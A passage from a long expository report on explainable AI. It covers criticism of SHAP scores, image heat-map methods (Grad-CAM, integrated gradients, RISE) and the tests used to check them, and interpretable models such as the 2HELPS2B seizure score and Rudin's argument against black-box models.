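When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Changing feature 1 alone leaves the output at 0, whereas changing any one of the other three alone turns it to 1. Yet feature 1 gets the largest score, 0.17, and each of the others gets −0.12. This is because the average output is 3/16 across all possible inputs but 3/8 across those where feature 1 is 0.

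They then checked all 65,534 functions of four such features, excluding the two whose output never changes. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, but across all functions this happened for about 10% of inputs. An irrelevant feature ranked first, as in the example, for about 0.16% of inputs. Nobody knows how closely these functions resemble models in use.

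The result also depends on the meaning of "irrelevant". Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values, once fixed, guarantee the prediction. Feature 1 is irrelevant in this sense, but the model still uses it, because changing feature 1 would change the output if feature 4 were 1 and features 2 and 3 were still 0. The SHAP score arguably describes feature 1's average effect correctly, but a loan officer who takes the top-scoring feature as the reason for this decision would be wrong.

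Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that the misleading rankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no features. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) extends the criticism to models that predict quantities.

The same researchers soon softened their conclusion. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attributed the faults to the quantity that SHAP divides among the features, which is the model's expected output, rather than to Shapley's method of dividing it. They proposed replacements for that quantity and a small change to the SHAP software that would remove some of the faults with little effect on its speed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that a new quantity eliminates all the faults they had found.

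One way to build such a score is to give a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, features 2, 3 and 4 would then get a third each and feature 1 would get nothing. This is an improvement for someone asking which features guaranteed a decision. But it measures something different from ordinary SHAP, and it still wouldn't show an applicant how much debt to pay off.

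### Use for debugging, and use since the criticism

A more modest defence is that engineers should use the scores only as leads for debugging. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to consider alongside other checks. The "Posting" example from LIME's first tests supports this use, because the researchers could check the highlighted word against the training data. An unfaithful score wastes some time but does little other harm if someone checks it.

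Bilodeau and colleagues' results limit this defence, because checking whether a model uses features it should ignore is a debugging task, and SHAP did poorly at it. A high score can justify examining a feature more closely, but a developer can't conclude from a low score that the model ignores the feature. The defence also assumes that whoever built the model wants to find its faults. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model whose LIME or SHAP explanations hide a bias. An outside auditor therefore needs evidence beyond the explanations.

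Researchers now understand much better what each version of SHAP measures, but they still dispute the definitions and have not agreed on a single replacement. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that Shapley scores for a feature's overall importance can credit irrelevant features, so they are a poor guide to which features matter scientifically. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats conditional and interventional SHAP as two options and compares them on US census data.

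Public money also paid for some of the criticism. Kumar and colleagues credited the National Science Foundation and a DARPA program other than XAI. Marques-Silva and Huang credited a French public investment program and a European Union project on AI in manufacturing. A funder who judged explanation research only by its tools would miss this work, which identified cases where users should not trust a tool they already had.

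There is no good evidence that the criticism reduced the use of LIME or SHAP. Most of the AI-using financial firms in the Bank of England's survey used SHAP in 2024, four years after Kumar and colleagues' paper and two years after the work on disagreement and impossibility. Létoffé and colleagues, themselves critics of SHAP, described it in 2024 as arguably among the most widely used methods of its kind. Google and Amazon still recommended it in 2026. Use may have fallen anyway, since the survey gives no earlier figure for SHAP, and growth in AI could hide a decline in the share of developers who use it.

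SHAP's convenience helps explain its continued use, and its mathematical theory also attracts users. In Krishna and colleagues' study, one participant preferred a method because it was "more rigorous" based on "the paper and axioms". But SHAP's axioms only guarantee a consistent way of dividing up a number. To find out whether the scores can be used to answer a particular question about a model, someone has to change the model's inputs and see how its output changes.

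## Heat maps that explain image models

Every pixel is an input feature for an image model, and even a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them. A list with a score for each one would be too long to make sense of, so explanation methods show the scores as a heat map, with colours over the parts of the picture that mattered most. Three well-known methods for making heat maps are Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and RISE.

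### Grad-CAM: combining the network's feature maps

Many image models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to parts of objects, such as an ear or a wheel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined the feature maps from the last convolutional layer into one heat map for a chosen class, such as "dog":

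1. Run the network on the picture and keep the last layer's feature maps.
2. For each feature map, calculate how much the score for "dog" would rise if the numbers in the map rose slightly. The average over the whole map is its weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
4. Set negative totals to zero, because they probably belong to other objects, and stretch the grid over the picture.

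The heat map is max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ), where *A*ₖ is feature map *k* and *α*ₖ is its weight. For example, a map that detects ears might have a weight of 2, and a map that detects wheels a weight of −1. A spot where the ear map is 3 and the wheel map is 0 scores 6. A spot where the ear map is 0 and the wheel map is 4 would score −4, but the formula replaces negative scores with 0.

Grad-CAM is fast, but on two standard networks its heat map is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, so it can show where a cat is but not the stripes that make it a tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied the heat map by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that picks out fine detail, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

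In a test of this sharper version, 54 online workers compared two networks that had made the same correct prediction. One network was more accurate overall, but the workers saw only the explanations. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that the more accurate network was clearly more reliable, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

A heat map for a class does not show how much probability the model assigns to that class. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues subtly altered a picture of a cat and a dog until the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". Grad-CAM's maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the two animals. The researchers regarded this as robustness, but a person who saw only the cat map would not have known that the network assigned almost no probability to "cat".

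### Integrated gradients: adding up small changes

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss a feature that matters. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if the feature were 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided this by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and gradually turning it into the real picture. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along the way. The score for pixel *i* is:

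IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

Here *x* is the picture, *x*′ is the baseline, *F* is the model's output, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the feature's value of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, software approximates the integral using 20 to 300 steps along the path.

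As with SHAP, the scores from integrated gradients sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output, but the two methods can divide that total differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives the first input the full score of 1, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer seemed "somewhat subjective".

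They had also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four other sets of properties that do identify the method uniquely. The mathematics is now sounder, but someone still has to choose which properties to require and which baseline to use.

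The choice of baseline can greatly affect the scores. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung leaves air around it, because the dark pixels that show the collapse would score near zero.

### RISE: covering parts of the picture at random

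Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, described a method that needs no access to the network's internals. It divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, hides each cell with a probability of one half, blurs the edges of the mask and shifts it slightly. It then runs the model on the masked picture, and repeats the process 4,000 or 8,000 times, depending on the network. A pixel's score is the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible:

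*S*(*λ*) ≈ [1 / (*p* × *N*)] × Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) × *M*ᵢ(*λ*)

*N* is the number of masks, *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) is the model's confidence for picture *I* under mask *i*, *M*ᵢ(*λ*) is how visible pixel *λ* is under that mask, and *p* is the average visibility. Suppose a picture has two regions, a sheep and some grass. The model's confidence in "sheep" is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with only the sheep, 0.2 with only the grass and 0.1 with neither. The sheep scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and the grass scores (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55.

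A network given a photograph of several sheep also detected a cow. RISE showed that the evidence for "cow" came from the one black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep.

To compare methods, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted each picture's highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. On a standard network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and Grad-CAM 0.123 (lower is better). RISE's advantage is modest, and the test may favor it because both hide parts of the picture. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* also lists RISE and integrated gradients among the methods that take substantially longer than a simple gradient calculation.

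### Who paid for the three methods

Petsiuk and colleagues, all at Boston University, acknowledged partial support from the XAI program for RISE. The acknowledgement names only the program, but RISE very probably came from its Berkeley team. Gunning and Aha list Boston University researchers as part of that team, and Petsiuk and Saenko also worked on the team's Guided Zoom. DARPA helped pay for both the RISE method and its implementation in XAITK-Saliency.

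The program did not fund the invention of the other two methods. Sundararajan and colleagues worked at Google and named no outside grant. Grad-CAM's funders in 2017 included the National Science Foundation, the Navy and Army research offices, private foundations, Google and Amazon. Its 2020 journal version also lists a DARPA XAI grant to two of the researchers, but Grad-CAM first appeared in October 2016, seven months before the program's teams started work.

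### Replacing the network's weights with random ones

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a simple test:

1. Make a heat map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
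3. Do the same for the next layer, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with measures of similarity.

| Method | What happened to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | It changed substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | It changed substantially | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but positive and negative scores became scrambled | Mixed |
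| Guided backpropagation | It hardly changed | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | It hardly changed | Fail |

Integrated gradients had a mixed result partly because it multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the outline of a bird can show through even when the gradients are random. When the researchers kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs. A viewer could easily have thought the explanation was still sound.

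In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Some of the maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Edges often coincide with the object in a picture, so a map that highlights them can look like a plausible explanation of almost any correct prediction.

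These results complicate the earlier finding about trust, because the workers who recognised the better network were looking at Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the test. The two networks in that study had different architectures, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can reflect a network's architecture even if it ignores what the network has learned. The workers may have picked up on the difference in architecture.

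Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckles would pass, because new weights would produce new speckles.

A failed test can also be ambiguous. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth? (2023)* notes that the similarity measures sometimes distinguished maps that looked much the same, so the result can depend on the measure. The shuffled-label test is also hard to interpret for handwritten digits on a blank background. A network that has memorised false labels still has to use the digit's pixels, because the picture contains nothing else, so a faithful map might well highlight them.

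Researchers still use the weight test on new kinds of model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers (2025)* applied it to HiT, an image model that processes pictures in patches, and found that randomising the weights changed the maps greatly.

### Removing the pixels and retraining

A more demanding test is whether the highlighted pixels contain the information that a model needs. Deleting them and rerunning the model is an unreliable way to find out, because the model can make errors simply because the altered pictures look unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on pictures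 with the same damage, it reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still contained much of the useful information, so most of the original fall must have happened because they were unlike the pictures the first network was trained on.

They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test picture, removes the top-ranked ones and trains new networks from scratch. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. These are the results after removing 90% of the pixels, averaged over five networks:

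| How the researchers chose the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradients | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (using gradients) | 11.1% |
| VarGrad (using gradients) | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. Plain gradients had passed the weight test, so a map can depend on what a network has learned and still do poorly at locating the useful information. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both add random noise to a picture 15 times and calculate the gradients each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad measures how much the gradients vary. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why this worked so well, and they did not test Grad-CAM or RISE.

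Retraining creates another problem, because the test scores an explanation of one network by the accuracy of a different one. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by the left ear, and a faithful map highlights that ear. When that ear is removed from the images, a new network can learn to use the right ear, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the problem of duplicate information and removed pixels in stages partly to detect it.

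*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization (2019)* points out that the positions of the missing pixels can also give the new network a clue to the answer. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the network can still recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

Another objection is that the test favours smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information (2021)*, Grad-CAM did well on a set of small pictures, while removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients did not reduce accuracy. The researchers suspected that smoothness was helping Grad-CAM slightly, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, and its score rose to a similar level. One likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing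 patch. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects.

This dispute continues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain (2023)*, in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, advises more caution in using the test, and lists more than a dozen papers that have relied on it.

Neither the weight test nor ROAR came from the XAI program. Google researchers did most of the work, and neither paper lists an outside grant.

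### Finding disease in medical images

Radiologists can mark where a disease appears in an image, and researchers can compare heat maps with those marks. Arun and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heat-map methods on two sets of images. They also trained networks specifically to locate disease, using images with the disease already marked.

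All eight methods failed at least one of the study's criteria, and all located disease less well than the specialised networks. When the researchers randomised the models' weights, five of the eight methods failed on one set of images and two on the other. Most of the maps were also less consistent across separately trained models than the specialised networks were. An earlier paper on the project, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging (2020)*, describes a similar comparison on chest X-rays, using boxes drawn around areas of pneumonia.

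*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps with radiologists. The study tested seven methods on ten conditions, including fluid around the lungs, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on diseased areas that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid.

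Grad-CAM also located disease better when the model was more confident, but a doctor might most want an explanation when the model is unsure. The research team concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Scans made up of many slices are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from three sets of scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the disease, and none pointed accurately to its centre. A strict reviewer could hardly account for zero out of 150, though this was one radiologist's judgment of one type of network, in a paper proposing an alternative.

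A map that misses the disease may still be faithful to the model. If a model detects pneumonia from something outside the lungs, a faithful map should highlight that instead. Petsiuk and colleagues made the same point about a model that recognises cars by the road beneath them. Localisation scores therefore can't distinguish an unfaithful map from a faithful map of a model that relies on the wrong evidence. In either case, a doctor who uses the map to find disease will look in the wrong place. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend using a network trained to locate disease when the doctor needs its location.

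Heat maps remain a standard topic in medical AI. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes maps that showed the contours of a brain tumour in MRI scans. An edge detector might produce something similar, so these maps are less reassuring than they look.

### Displaying a map and helping a doctor

Researchers often produce medical heat maps without checking them against where the disease appears in the image. For example, *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes a model that looks for signs of tuberculosis in the chest X-rays of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States. The researchers made heat maps with Grad-CAM and another method and examined a small selection, but they had no images with the disease marked to compare them with. They described this step as "primarily exploratory".

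All these studies tested research models, so they don't show how many authorised medical devices display heat maps. Authorisation alone is not evidence that a map helps, because a device can make accurate predictions and still display a useless map. A map in a device that doctors use is at step 4 of the adoption scale, and would reach step 5 only if doctors made better decisions with the map than without it.

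### Finding shortcuts

The case for heat maps is stronger during development. Suppose one hospital prints a marking in the corner of its X-rays and also treats unusually many pneumonia patients. A model could learn to predict pneumonia from the marking, score well on images from that hospital and fail elsewhere. If a map highlights the corner, an engineer can cover the marking and see whether the prediction changes.

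Selvaraju and colleagues found a real shortcut this way. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and it was right on 82% of a separate test set. Grad-CAM suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses without increasing the total number of pictures, accuracy rose to 90%.

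Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a different kind of fault in a network that analysed molecules. Several atoms received identical scores even though they had different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which did not properly combine information about atoms and their bonds.

In both cases the map led the researchers to a flaw that they could confirm without it. A map that shows nothing unusual is much weaker evidence that a model has no such flaw. A shortcut such as the overall brightness of an X-ray has no location to highlight, like the sepia tint that LIME could not reveal. Bilodeau and colleagues' results on images suggest that a map may fail to highlight even a marking in the corner, so an engineer who knows about the marking should cover it and rerun the model whatever the map shows.

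## Models simple enough to read directly

A developer who uses SHAP scores or heat maps has to check that they match the model before relying on them. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose calculation people can read directly as the explanation. Two common kinds are points-based risk scores, which doctors have used for decades, and additive models, which replace the points for each input with a curve.

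### A score that a doctor can add up

Critically ill patients can have seizures without any outward sign. Doctors detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) introduced a score called 2HELPS2B that estimates a patient's risk of seizures.

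| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second | 1 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |

A patient with a previous seizure and brief rhythmic bursts scores 3, which means a 50% risk. A score of 0 means 5%, 1 means 12% and 2 means 27%. For a score *s*, the risk is 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − *s*)), but a doctor only needs to remember the list.

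An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the score's findings and points from 5,427 EEG recordings, though the score looks like something a committee of doctors might have written. RiskSLIM searches for whole-number points that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for each finding used. Because the number of possible combinations is enormous, the usual shortcut is to fit an ordinary statistical model and round its coefficients. With the same limits on size, this shortcut gave an average error of 8.9 percentage points in the predicted risks, compared with 2.7 for RiskSLIM.

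### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves' values to make a prediction. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft distributes as free software, builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that feature. Adding all the trees for debt, for example, produces a single graph of how debt affects the prediction. An EBM can also include a few pairs of features that matter in combination.

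Suppose a lender's records show that 20% of ordinary applicants default, 30% of those with only a low income, 50% of those with only large debts, and 80% of those with both. These are the figures from the earlier SHAP example. A simplified EBM could reproduce them by adding up log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

| Part of the model | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.39 |
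| Low income | +0.54 |
| Large debts | +1.39 |
| Low income and large debts together | +0.85 |
| Total | 1.39, or an 80% risk |

Without the fourth row, the model would predict only 63%. Unlike ordinary SHAP scores, the model shows the loan officer this extra risk separately.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known fault revealed by a readable model comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana of Microsoft and colleagues, describes how a rule-based model in the project learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld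 that treatment from people who needed it.

A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to pneumonia data and found the asthma effect in its graphs, where a doctor could remove or correct it.

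The model accurately reflected past outcomes, so a test score would not have exposed the fault. Someone also had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognise that the rule was dangerous. Removing the asthma term does not show how risky asthma is without intensive care, and other features linked to asthma may still carry some of the effect.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on 2HELPS2B, made the most influential case for readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

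This objection is a little too strong in general, because a simplification can be good enough for a particular purpose, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. It is more convincing when a judge or a rejected applicant needs the actual reason for one decision.

Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the simpler model could use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS did not use race.

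Rudin also had practical objections. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, with independent errors, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin's alternative used three rules to predict arrest within two years. It predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. The model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they would flag a young man with no criminal record, and many people would object to that. Readability can therefore reduce adoption, as it did among the law students who saw the bail model directly.

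Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performed equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model was. It seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence a ban would need. Rudin told AIhub that opaque models were generally fine for advertising, or where a person could check the output afterwards.

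### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin called DARPA's assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth, at least as a general rule. She argued that accurate, readable models often exist because very different methods tend to perform about equally well on the same data. If many different models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple. This makes a simple, accurate model likely but not certain, and the argument is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict and each column of the data already means something, such as income or age.

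Reading a model can also help people improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

### The FICO challenge

The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose scores dominate US consumer credit, ran a contest for explainable models in 2018. It supplied about 10,000 real applications for home equity lines of credit. Entrants had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain the predictions.

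Rudin's team at Duke entered an additive model that sorted 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group produced its own estimate of risk, and the model combined the ten. Where appropriate, the team forced the curves to move in one direction, so that a longer credit history, for instance, could never raise the predicted risk. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared it with other models:

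| Model | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Simpler additive model without groups | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Best neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| IBM's rule-learning method | 71.1% | 0.621 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 50%. Results varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the first four models are effectively equal. The XGBoost and neural network results also depended on how Duke divided features into bands. On the original data, XGBoost scored 70.9% and no neural network scored above 69.9%.

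This is good evidence that readability did not reduce performance on this problem. But the evidence comes from one dataset, the team was testing its own model, and about half the borrowers defaulted. Chen and colleagues thought the group's risk was unusually hard to predict, which would leave a complex model little room to do better.

IBM won the contest with an even simpler model, which had two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper about IBM's explanation software, reports that the model was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best models. The judges gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions, asked them to work out the predictions, and counted the time this took. A short list of rules has an obvious advantage in such a test. The low AUC in Duke's comparison suggests a drawback for lenders, who may want to rank applicants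 by risk as well as accept or reject them.

Accounts of the challenge's purpose differ. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, entrants had to build a complicated black box and explain it, and one team broke the rules by submitting a readable model. FICO described the task more broadly, as combining accuracy with explainability. It concluded that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable", which is an odd conclusion because the winning entry had two rules.

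Neither team reported that a lender had adopted its model, and the contest did not measure lending decisions. The Duke team had doubted that a lender would want to adopt its model. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) suspected that they had served FICO's customers better than they had served FICO, which might prefer to keep a "secret sauce". Lenders can already attach SHAP scores to a model without revealing how it works. Traditional credit scores also add up points from a few categories, but a simple formula does not help an applicant if the company keeps it secret.

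### 2HELPS2B in hospitals

The seizure score has gone much further. Making it readable did reduce its performance. Its AUC was 0.819, compared with 0.837 for a statistical model that could use 21 variables and unrestricted weights. The study did not compare it with a neural network, so an opaque model might have done better still.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals and found an AUC of 0.804. They showed that doctors could calculate it from the first hour of EEG and use it to decide how long to keep monitoring. They recommended stopping after that hour for a score of 0, continuing to 12 hours for a score of 1, and continuing to at least 24 hours for a score of 2 or more. At each level, the chance of missing a seizure over the next three days was about 3% to 4%.

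The most impressive results come from the developers. Kingery reports in *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* that after a year at two hospitals, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6%, which allowed the hospitals to monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved $6.1 million. The patient figure may be an estimate of capacity rather than a count of patients, because cutting the time per patient by 63.6% would make room for 2.75 times as many. In 2020, Struck and colleagues still listed cost-effectiveness in practice and effects on patients' health as questions for future research.

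A more recent study found a smaller benefit. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added the score to EEG reports at three Texas hospital sites and compared monitoring times before and after:

| Score | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours | 12 hours |
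| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues reported a reduction of 22.5%, short of their 30% target. That figure matches the drop from December, the higher of the two months before the change, to February, the lowest of the four months after it. The averages in the table imply a reduction of about 15%. No patient with a score of 2 or less had a detected seizure after the change. This is reassuring, but the study was small and did not measure costs or effects on patients' health.

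Although doctors could see exactly how the score worked and how much monitoring was recommended, they monitored patients with a score of 0 for 16 times as long as recommended. They sometimes had good reasons. Some patients were heavily sedated, and others had suffered a cardiac arrest, after which doctors may use EEG to judge the chance of recovery.

*Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* reported early results from the University of North Carolina, in which monitoring became shorter for low- and moderate-risk patients without affecting seizure detection. Doctors detected notably fewer seizures in high-risk patients, but that group was too small to support a conclusion. In 2025, an investigator at the university told VJNeurology, in *The 2HELPS2B score*, that low-risk patients had needed fewer hours of monitoring and that detection had not suffered.

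Duke University's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025) quotes an estimate by Brandon Westover, one of the developers, that at least 90% of hospitals with EEG services in intensive care use the 2HELPS2B score. The estimate is not based on a survey, but the separate studies confirm that hospitals use the score. 2HELPS2B is clearly at step 4 of the adoption scale, and arguably reaches step 5 if saving monitoring time without missing seizures counts as a better decision. These studies compare having the score with not having it, so they do not show that an opaque model giving the same advice would have done worse. Westover attributes the score's spread to its simplicity, which is plausible because hospital staff can add up six numbers without new software.

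### Images and language

Assigning points to a short list of pixels would be useless because a pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. The network chooses a species by adding up the similarities, so the comparisons are part of its actual calculation. The early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train.

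This improves on a heat map, but only the last stage is readable. Ordinary neural-network layers still determine what counts as similar, and a person who sees two matching bird heads can't tell whether the match depends on shape, colour or something in the background.

Language is harder still for simple models, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. An additive model can assign points to words and use them to sort posts by topic, but no points score or set of curves can translate a document or write software as a large language model can. Rudin's evidence is therefore a good reason for a bank to try a readable model first, but it is little help to someone who has to understand a large neural network.

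### Readable models can still mislead

People can misread a simple model too. A lender's curve shows how debt is associated with default, but an applicant may wrongly assume that paying off a debt will reduce the real risk by the amount the curve shows. The model can also split a contribution among related features, as SHAP can, so if a lender entered debt twice, the 1.39 for debt might be divided into two smaller numbers.

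A simple score is also easy to reuse for a new purpose. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the seizure score is related to regaining consciousness and to death in hospital. Doctors would need new evidence before using it to predict either outcome, even if they understood exactly how it assigns points.

### Who paid, and for what

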